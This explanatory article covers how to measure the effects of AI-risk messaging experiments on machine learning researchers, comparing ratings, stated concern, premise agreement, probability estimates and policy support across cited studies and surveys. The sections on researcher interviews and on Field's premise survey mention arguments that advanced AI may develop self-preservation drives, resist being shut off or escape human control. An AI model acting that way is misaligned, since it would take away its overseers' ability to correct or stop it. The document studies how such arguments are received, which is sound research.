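# Choosing outcome measures for AI risk messaging experiments on researchers

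## What is an AI risk messaging experiment, and what can it measure?

An AI risk messaging experiment tests how people respond to an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. The argument is usually that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, and that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to read either the argument or a different text, then compares what the two groups answer or do. Most participants so far have been members of the general public. Experiments on machine learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, are rare. The people who want these experiments usually want more scientists to work on AI safety, and hope to learn which messages help.

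"Help" can mean several things. A researcher may enjoy an essay, accept one step of its argument, feel somewhat more worried, and then return to the same project as before. The message worked if the outcome is her rating of the essay, but had no effect if the outcome is her research. The choice of outcome therefore largely determines what experimenters can conclude, whichever message they test.

### Random assignment and the control text

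Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an early, simple example. The experiment assigned about three thousand of the blog's readers to read one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI poses a serious risk. The fifth was a control essay about whether we live in a computer simulation, which gave one group something long to read that didn't make the AI risk argument. Everyone then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Readers of the risk essays reported more concern than readers of the control essay, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would plausibly produce.

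That gap is the treatment effect, which is the average outcome in the message arm minus the average outcome in the control arm. An "arm" is one of the groups in an experiment.

The effect of a message on one person is the difference between what she thinks after reading it and what she would think at that same moment had she never seen it. Nobody can observe the second of these. J-PAL's *why randomize?*, a short guide from a research centre known for randomized evaluations of social programmes, calls it the "counterfactual". The experiment needs a control arm to stand in for the counterfactual, and this works well only if the control arm's members resemble those of the message arm in everything that bears on the outcome. If people picked their own essay, those who already worried about AI would tend to pick the one about AI. With random assignment and enough participants, both arms have on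 average the same mix of sceptics and enthusiasts, and of traits that no survey measured. Assigning essays by a birth-date digit works nearly as well as a computer's draw, since the digit has no connection with opinions about AI, although a reader who saw the rule could quietly choose a different essay.

The meaning of the result depends partly on what the control group reads. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of similar experiments in economics, points out that a message can change answers merely by bringing a topic to mind. If the control group reads nothing, a difference between the groups could come from the argument, the reminder or both. An "active" control text gives different information on the same issue, so that both groups have the issue in mind. The simulation essay only partly met this standard, because it matched the effort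 of reading but didn't remind readers of AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a stricter control and a more relevant population. It randomly assigned 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use of AI, which didn't mention human extinction or AI that outperforms scientists. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect the warnings rather than just reading about AI, although the control article might itself make people slightly more worried, which would shrink the difference. Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or roughly 22 per text if they split evenly, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

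Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable during the experiment. J-PAL lists two conditions that seem especially relevant when the participants are researchers. The message must not spread from one arm to the other, which is a real possibility when participants share a laboratory. And if some outcomes are missing, they must be missing for the same kinds of people in each arm. If sceptics in the message arm abandon the survey partway through an alarming essay, while sceptics in the other arm finish theirs, the message arm's measured concern will be too high.

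### The same people, before and after

A simpler design has no control arm and asks the same people the same question before and after the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. A moderated conversation that included counterarguments followed, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the average probability they assigned to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

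The event may not account for the whole six-point change. According to J-PAL, a before-and-after comparison is valid only if the programme was the sole influence on the outcome over the period. Outside news is unlikely to explain much of a change over about an hour, though it could over a month. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard someone argue for a high risk may feel social pressure to report one. Forty people also completed the first survey but not the second, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave, the results from the remaining 89 overstate the event's effect.

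Answers of this kind also change for reasons unrelated to the message. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, asked members of the American public for a probability of catastrophe before and after a short argument. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their number, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A control arm shows how much answers change without the message.

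Demand effects are changes in participants' answers that come from guessing what the experimenter hopes to find, and they can survive randomization. Suppose the Harvard organisers had randomly sent half the audience to a talk on some other science and questioned both halves afterwards. The difference between the halves would not have included any effect of answering the same question twice, but it would still have included the effect of pressure to please, since only one half would have felt it.

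Haaland and colleagues note that surveying participants before the message is still useful in a randomized experiment, because it makes the estimate more precise and shows whether people with different starting views responded differently. But participants may anchor on their first answer. Slate Star Codex gave the first survey to only half the readers for this reason, and found that both halves changed in the same way.

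### Who the researchers are

"Researchers" in these studies typically means people who have published papers at one of three leading machine learning conferences: Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes NeurIPS as a broad venue that brings the AI community together each year and has hosted many landmark breakthroughs. Experimenters can take the names of people to contact from the published papers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about one in ten responded.

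Field-building aims to increase the number and quality of people doing AI safety research. Vael Gates, who founded a field-building nonprofit called Arkose, also uses the word for growing the governance community. Conference authors appeal to field-builders because they already know how to do machine learning research, and also because of how the field developed. People worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Many established researchers have had little contact with the resulting ideas. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

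Arkose approached such people directly. *Arkose is closing* reports one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, of whom 179 came from emails to authors at the three conferences. Only 52% of those called gave feedback right afterwards. Of these, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 41% of everyone called. Without a control arm, we can't tell how many would have become involved anyway.

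Two common next steps for an interested researcher are joining a reading group and doing a safety fellowship. A reading group is a small group that meets regularly to discuss papers its members have read beforehand, and joining one takes a few hours. A safety fellowship is a selective programme, usually lasting weeks or months, that trains people to do AI safety research. It takes far more time and often ends in a piece of work, such as Field's survey, which was a project of the ERA fellowship in Cambridge.

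### What an experimenter can record

A message might work on a researcher in stages. She finds it worth her time, accepts at least one of its premises, and becomes more concerned. She then supports some rule or public policy, intends to act herself, takes a first small action, and eventually does safety research for years. This sequence is a guess about how persuasion works, and people can skip steps. Someone might join a reading group out of curiosity or because a friend runs it, without being particularly worried about AI.

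The earliest stage is message appraisal, in which participants rate the text itself. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* is a pilot study in which about 28 conference authors rated introductory readings and talks on how much they liked and agreed with them and how informative they were. The same people rated all the materials and there was no control text, so the study could rank the materials but not estimate a treatment effect.

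Premise agreement measures whether a person agrees with a single step of the argument. Field had participants rate nine statements before and after the reading, all taken from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Stated concern is broader and can mean how worried a person is, how much priority they give the problem, or how likely they think catastrophe is.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides a usable scale for measuring policy support and a rare example of random assignment among AI researchers. Participants imagined they had come to believe that a company's most advanced model has subjective experience, and said whether they would support the project. About 54% of researchers supported it in the control version, against 22% in a version without safeguards. Researchers' stated support can therefore shift a great deal, at least when the experimenter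 changes the facts of the scenario. Shifting it with an argument is probably harder, because the facts stay the same and the reader has to see them differently.

One study of British adults distinguished between intending to act and acting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had participants talk with an AI model that urged them to sign a real petition, while the control arm talked with a model about a neutral topic. Participants then said whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go on to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and only those who completed every step counted as having signed. The share of an arm that signed is its take-up rate, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two arms' rates, which was 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments.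 For a researcher, booking a call with an organisation like Arkose would be a comparable first step.

Field-builders ultimately want sustained research, which is slow to appear. One reader of *Arkose is closing* asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or relevant publications among the people it called.

| Outcome | Sample item or recorded action | Source and population |
|---|---|---|
| Message appraisal | "Overall, how much did you like this content?" (1 to 7) | *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*; conference authors |
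| Premise agreement | "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (five points, disagree to agree) | Field; AI experts |
| Stated concern | "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" (1 to 10) | Slate Star Codex; blog readers |
| Policy support | Support for compulsory outside safety tests of new AI models (five points, oppose to support) | Invented item; scale from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers and the public |
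| Intention | "How likely are you to join an AI safety reading group this term?" (1 to 7) | Invented item, for researchers |
| First action | Signing a petition with name and email address | Hackenburg and colleagues; UK adults |
| Sustained research | Publishing AI safety papers in the three years after the message | Invented measure, for researchers |

### A hypothetical trial

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher recruits 800 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and randomly assigns 400 to read an argument about AI risk and 400 to read a control text of similar length. Immediately afterwards, each author rates their concern about AI risk from 1 to 7. The average rating is 4.45 in the message group and 4.00 in the control group, so the treatment effect is 0.45 points.

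Whether 0.45 is a lot depends on how much researchers differ from one another to begin with. The standard deviation, or SD, measures that spread; it is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. In the invented trial it is 1.5 points, and the effect in SD units is

0.45 ÷ 1.5 = 0.30 SD.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare studies whose scales have different lengths, such as the five points in Field's survey and the ten at Slate Star Codex. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 SD means that the average author in the message arm is more concerned than about 62% of the control arm, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The two arms still overlap heavily, so many people who read the argument remain less worried than many who did not. An effect of 0.30 SD is a generous assumption, given that in the second experiment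 by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI model raised British adults' support for a petition by 0.15 SD.

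## Does finding an argument compelling mean changing one's mind?

The hypothetical trial measured how worried authors felt after reading. Message appraisal would have been cheaper, because a few dozen people can each rate several texts without a control arm. Ratings would be a useful shortcut if the highest-rated texts were also the ones that changed readers' minds. A pilot study of researchers gives reasons to doubt that they are. A poll of the American public recorded both ratings and changes in belief, and found that the two do not always match.

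### What conference authors liked

Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran the pilot described in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* in 2022. They gave eight readings and recorded talks to researchers picked at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. They then combined the ratings of liking, agreement and informativeness, each from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral, into a single ranking of the materials by preference.

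| Preference | Material | Place in the reading order | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (introduction and three posts) | 2nd | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6th | 45 minutes |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1st, with Russell | 30 minutes for both |
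| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7th | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st, with Bowman | 30 minutes for both |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5th | 30 minutes |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4th | 30 minutes |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3rd | 30 minutes |

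Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, came first on all three questions. Carlsmith, a philosopher, came last on liking and informativeness and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and wanted material that was "realistic" rather than "speculative". Gates and Burns noted that the three least popular items were well liked among effective altruists, a community that tries to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. They concluded that machine learning researchers should write more short technical introductions for their peers.

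The order of neighbouring items in the ranking may mean little. One reader of the pilot compared the top two items on liking, Steinhardt's, which averaged 5.7, and Gates's, which averaged 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. (The standard error is roughly how much an average would typically vary if the survey were repeated with new participants.) If researchers in general liked both equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about 29% of the time. The calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups. Comparing each person's two scores would probably have been better at detecting a difference, but Gates had not expected a significant one either.

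The design also makes it hard to know what participants were reacting to. Everyone went through the materials in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts, and a different order might have produced different scores. Participants could also see who wrote each piece. One reader proposed putting the names of high-status researchers on the less popular texts to see whether ratings rose. Gates agreed that status matters, although they are not an AI researcher and their own talk did well. A larger study could shuffle the order and remove the names from half the copies.

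### Texts that say little about risk

Several readers questioned whether the pilot had measured persuasion at all. One observed that Steinhardt's posts, which mainly argue that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, deal with AI risk mostly in part of the last post assigned. A good enough essay on an unrelated subject could have ranked first on the three questions. Another reader thought that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces might be the most direct of the eight about existential risk. If so, participants may have disliked the conclusion more than the writing, and a field-builder who switched to gentler texts could earn better ratings by leaving out the claim that researchers were supposed to consider.

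Readers disagreed about the effect of the popular texts. One guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and continue the same career, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is a real research field. Another thought an uncontroversial text might start researchers thinking and make them more receptive some months later. Gates accepted that the materials differed in content as well as presentation, and said they had no data on what researchers think after different kinds of material. Either guess could be right, and ratings of the texts can't show which.

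Someone also asked whether participants knew that Gates, who was running the survey, had made one of the talks. Gates thought they did, and that anyone could have inferred that both organisers supported AI safety work. Participants were still waiting to be paid, which gave them a reason to be polite, and such politeness can cause demand effects. Gates doubted that it had changed the results much, because participants criticised the materials freely and their comments on the talk seemed to be about its content. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants may have found it easier to criticise a stranger's essay than a talk by the person who was about to pay them.

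In 2025, Field repeated the pilot's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written for them, but still complained of a lack of data about which safety arguments experts find most plausible.

### A compelling argument about music

The AI Impacts poll measured both how compelling participants found a text and what they believed about AI risk. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They recruited participants through Positly, an online recruitment service, and selected only for being in America. Participants estimated the probability of catastrophe, defined as human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

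Ten of the texts were arguments of the kind collected in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The premises of one are that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, that people won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to gain power. Its conclusion is that AI will end up controlling the future. The eleventh text was a control. Participants saw it described as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

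In the main round, the average probability rose by about 1.3% for the ten real arguments. The control ranked third best on compellingness, even though it was third worst at raising people's probability estimates.

AI Impacts took this result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. One reader of the poll suggested a more charitable explanation, that participants may have found the text a good argument about music. Participants rated how compelling the argument was, but the question didn't specify what it was supposed to be an argument for. Researchers could test this explanation in a future study by asking how strong a reason the text gives to think that AI threatens humanity. If the explanation is right, the music text should rank last.

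The exact order of the texts in both rankings is uncertain. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 on compellingness. If participants were spread evenly, about 45 people read each text. Assuming their ratings had an SD of 1.2 points, the difference between two texts' averages would have a standard error of about 0.25, a quarter of the range from 2 to 3. The ranking on belief change is just as uncertain, since on average only about nine readers of each text moved up and seven moved down. The music text's third place could therefore be luck, but luck is less likely to explain why it scored about as well as the real arguments.

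In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, and those who lowered it often said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the two later rounds for which AI Impacts reports removing the counterarguments, probabilities rose overall. Someone can consistently find an argument compelling and still lower their probability if they find the objections stronger, because the compellingness question covered only the argument, while the probability reflected everything on the page.

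Other answers are harder to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. Across the texts, AI Impacts judged that compellingness was related to belief change, "but not closely so".

### Trouble with the probabilities

Asking for a probability before and after reading comes closer to measuring what the experimenter wants to know, but in this poll the answers depended heavily on how participants entered them. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range, and those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young attributed this to the two lowest buttons, for less than 1% and for 1–5%, making small answers look socially acceptable.

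The response format also affected how often people appeared to change their estimates. Sliders produced extra changes in both directions. AI Impacts also found that people switched buttons about as often as they changed a typed number, even though buttons should hide many changes. A person whose estimate went from 10% to 20%, for example, would press the same 5–25% button both times. The share of participants who "updated" therefore can't be compared between a study that used sliders and one that used text boxes. A randomized trial can tolerate this noise if both arms use the same format, although it will need more participants to detect a given effect.

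A lower probability can even mean that an argument worked. The text about expert opinion did worst at raising probabilities, and it gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the chance of extinction. Answers in the poll averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. As one reader pointed out, people who started above 5% might well move down towards the experts' figure. If a participant dropped from 24% to 10% for this reason, the text would have persuaded them, but an experimenter hoping to raise concern would record a failure.

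One result does favour the probability question over the rating. The texts that Grace and Young considered weakest, including the music control, were roughly the worst at raising probabilities. But they call the exercise a "small and scrappy poll", done without careful analysis or error checking. It is reasonable to conclude that ratings and belief change can diverge among the American public. We can't tell from the poll how often they do, and it included no researchers.

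### Asking people whether they changed their minds

One reader of the pilot would have replaced the question about agreement with "how much did this change your mind?" This question needs no earlier survey, but it is easy to say yes to someone who has just tried to inform you, so the answers may overstate how many people changed their minds. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Of those who responded, 79% reported increased concern, compared with the 20% who raised their probability in the AI Impacts poll. The materials and questions differed, and people may feel more worried without revising a number, so the gap doesn't measure exaggeration alone.

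Interviews with AI researchers provide better evidence on this question. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, analysed conversations that Gates held in early 2022, nearly all with people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes.

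In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that judging the arguments valid during the interview did not predict a lasting effect, but saying "yes, I changed my mind" did, with a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A judgement of validity is closer to premise agreement than to a rating of the message, but ratings could fail for the same reason, because some people who approve of an argument already held its conclusion and have nothing to change. Prior agreement can also lower a rating. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post about a chatbot that argues AI is dangerous, one user who gave it a zero explained that they were already convinced.

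The correlation of 0.49 has several possible sources. The same person answered both questions for the same interviewer, so someone who said yes out of courtesy in March could have done so again in the autumn. Gates also tended not to ask the first question of people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, and looked at many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. The interviews had no control group. The direct question may be a decent way to identify which researchers a conversation affected but overestimate their number.

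### Screening texts with ratings

Researchers who study advertising and health campaigns have disagreed for years about whether ratings of a message's persuasiveness show how much it persuades. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, some studies find that people who rate a message as more persuasive are also more persuaded by it. Critics reply that this doesn't mean that a message with higher ratings persuades people more than one with lower ratings.

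| Reader | Essay A: rating | Essay A: rise in concern | Essay B: rating | Essay B: rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Sympathetic | 6 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |

Among the readers of each essay, those who gave higher ratings also became more concerned, and the correlation across all six readers is 0.45. An experimenter who saw only that correlation might trust the ratings and choose essay A, which was rated higher but raised concern half as much as essay B.

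There is some evidence against the critics. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of vaping prevention ads, in which the ads that participants initially found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings may well be more informative when every message argues for the same conclusion, as vaping prevention ads presumably do. The eight items in the researcher pilot argued for different conclusions, so a difference in ratings could reflect how controversial the claims were as much as how well each author argued for them.

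Ratings are most useful for catching texts that the intended readers reject. Gates and Burns paid people to get through their materials, but a researcher who receives the same link by email can close it after a paragraph and never reach the rest of the argument. A sample of about 30 is enough to catch such texts. With a standard error of 0.2, an average of 3.2 is clearly below neutral, while 5.7 and 5.4 are too close to choose between. Written comments also give the reasons behind a score, which help with revision because "too speculative" and "no evidence" would lead to different changes.

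The experimenter should then compare the texts that pass with a control text in a randomized experiment, measuring concern or some other change in the reader. Before dropping the other texts, the experimenter should look at the spread of individual scores for each one. A text that most researchers dislike may still strongly affect a few, and a programme that needs only a handful of new researchers might prefer it to one that everybody finds pleasant.

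## What do concern, agreement with premises and policy support each show?

After using ratings to remove the texts that readers reject, an experimenter needs questions that measure how the remaining texts change readers. The usual candidates are stated concern, agreement with premises and policy support, but a person's answer to one often predicts their answers to the others poorly. In a late 2024 survey of AI researchers, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but only 34% said that slower AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. An experimenter who claims that a message "raised support for AI safety" could be referring to either view.

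### Four ways to ask about concern

Those figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, summarises the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked 4,260 authors of AI papers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that worried them most.

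| Question to AI researchers | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
| How much concern does a powerful AI with badly set goals deserve over the next 30 years? | 46% substantial or extreme | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
| Should there be more or less AI safety research? | 72% more or much more | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
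| "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% existential risk | O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 |

These answers are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at one in ten and still name misinformation as her main worry, because she expects to see plenty of it this year. O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in media and policy. That seems a lot to conclude from an item on which no topic drew a large share of answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and another 4% named alignment and control, which many people would count as part of the same worry. In an experiment, the open question would miss any increase in concern that left something else in first place. Its advantage is that it doesn't suggest an answer, so a message that changed the responses would have had a substantial effect.

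Worry scales have the opposite weakness, because people can easily say they are worried about one more thing. In the 2024 answers, 83% of researchers thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and AI Impacts reports that in 2023 at least a third of participants thought the same about each of eleven scenarios. An alarming essay might raise all these ratings. Experimenters could check for this by including a scenario that the essay never mentions. If an essay about losing control of AI raises worry about deepfakes just as much, it has probably made readers gloomier about AI in general.

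Researchers can be both worried and optimistic about AI. In 2023, 68% of participants thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They could not report both views on a single scale from "AI will be good" to "AI will be bad".

Priority items, such as the one about safety research, come closest to measuring what a field-builder wants to know. But respondents can endorse "more" research without giving anything up. Asking them to divide a fixed research budget between AI safety and other parts of machine learning would be more informative, but would take longer.

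### How wording changes a probability

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods describes three versions of the extinction question. Each respondent received one at random. The first is the version in the table, another asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for each of the other two. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so researchers as a group gave a higher probability to the outcome from that one cause than to the outcome from any AI cause.

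Naming a mechanism may raise people's probability estimates for a catastrophe only because it makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. If so, a message that describes the mechanism vividly could raise readers' estimates in the same way, without giving them any new reason to expect one.

The meaning of a risk estimate also depends on how the survey defines catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and the world could recover from either. AI Impacts' definition is much narrower, though it still combines extinction with other kinds of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents may have been thinking mostly of those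 other kinds.

Researchers also give very different answers to questions that look nearly equivalent. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors report a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that all occupations will be fully automatable only by 2116. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 answers. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, people who saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, since nobody has repeated the finding and a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair reply for the median, but the smallest answers remain hard to interpret.

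As with response formats, a randomized trial can tolerate these wording effects if both arms answer the same question. Low participation is also a bigger problem for surveys than for trials. AI Impacts received answers from 10% of the addresses it wrote to in 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In a trial, low participation limits who the result applies to, but doesn't make the two arms differ.

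### Medians, means and ceilings

Most people give low probabilities of catastrophe and a few give very high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. Suppose ten researchers in a control arm answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.9%. Now consider two messages:

| Message | What changes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The person at 80% moves to 95% | 5% | 17.4% |
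| B | The three people at 5% move to 10% | 10% | 17.4% |

The means are identical, but message A affected only one person, who was already alarmed, while message B doubled the estimates of three people in the middle. Most field-builders would presumably prefer B. The median separates the two messages here, but it can change abruptly. Because people favour round numbers, it can stay at 5% while opinion drifts, then jump to 10% when slightly more than half of respondents give an estimate of at least 10%.

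Something like this may have happened between the last two AI Impacts surveys. The median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024 across the three versions combined. Concern probably rose, but it may have risen by less than "doubled" suggests.

An experimenter can avoid picking the most flattering summary by choosing one in advance. The share of people who answer 10% or more is easy to understand, but it ignores anyone who moves from 1% to 8%. Another option is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a move from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. This scale suits small probabilities, but answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite value on it, so the experimenter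 must decide how to handle them.

Rating scales have a ceiling, so someone who has already chosen 7 out of 7 can't report becoming more worried. If 40% of respondents start at the top and a message moves everyone else up by half a point, the average rises by only 0.3 points. A good message can therefore look weak in a sample of people who were already sympathetic. The usual remedy is to ask a question on which few people start at the extreme, such as how AI risk ranks against other problems.

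### Where a reader stops following the argument

Concern tells the experimenter that something changed but not which part of the argument did it. Premise items can. A simple version of the argument has three steps: people will build AI more capable than themselves, it will have goals that conflict with theirs, and they will fail to stop it. Imagine a researcher who gives the first step a probability of 0.9, the second 0.2 if the first is true, and the third 0.5 if both are. Her probability for the whole argument is

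0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09.

A message that made her certain of the first step would raise her overall estimate from 0.09 to 0.10. A message that raised the second step by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.3, would bring the estimate to 0.135. She mainly doubts the second step, so three pages on the speed of AI progress would do little to change her estimate. Agreement with a premise can also rise with no visible effect on concern, since hardly anyone would report a change from 9% to 10%.

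Field's 2025 survey is the best available evidence on these steps among AI experts. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Participants gave the answers below before they read anything.

| Statement | All who agreed | Academics' mean (1–5) | Safety researchers' mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
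| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
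| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Academics and safety researchers were fairly close on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but 1.64 points apart on a five-point scale on whether people could switch it off. No more than ten safety researchers took part, so small gaps in the table mean little, but one this large is hard to attribute to chance. If the aim is to bring academics closer to the safety researchers' view, a message about why an off switch might fail seems more promising than one about where AI drives come from. Only a randomized comparison could show whether it would persuade anyone.

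The last two rows are closer to stated concern than to steps of the argument, and they show how easily concern items can suggest different levels of concern. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they take the risk seriously but find the public discussion of it overheated. An experimenter who used only one of the two items would misclassify that person.

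Premise items have smaller problems too. Someone who believes we could turn off our AIs nearly every time can still reject "we can always just turn off our AIs" because of the word "always". Field's statements also don't specify a scenario, so a respondent who thinks AGI is centuries away may reject the claim about self-preservation because she can't picture the system, or accept it as a hypothetical. Beginning each item with "Suppose that AI systems become better than people at research" would remove this ambiguity. Field included both sceptical and worried statements, which helps because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

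### Familiarity with the ideas

Field found that beliefs came in two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated, to trust that AI could be switched off and to want AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to try to preserve itself and to favour caution. The first group also knew less about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly.

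Specialists often don't know one another's vocabulary, so these gaps are less damning than they may look. For example, 41% of participants were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. Field still suggests starting communication with the basic concepts, because the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with them.

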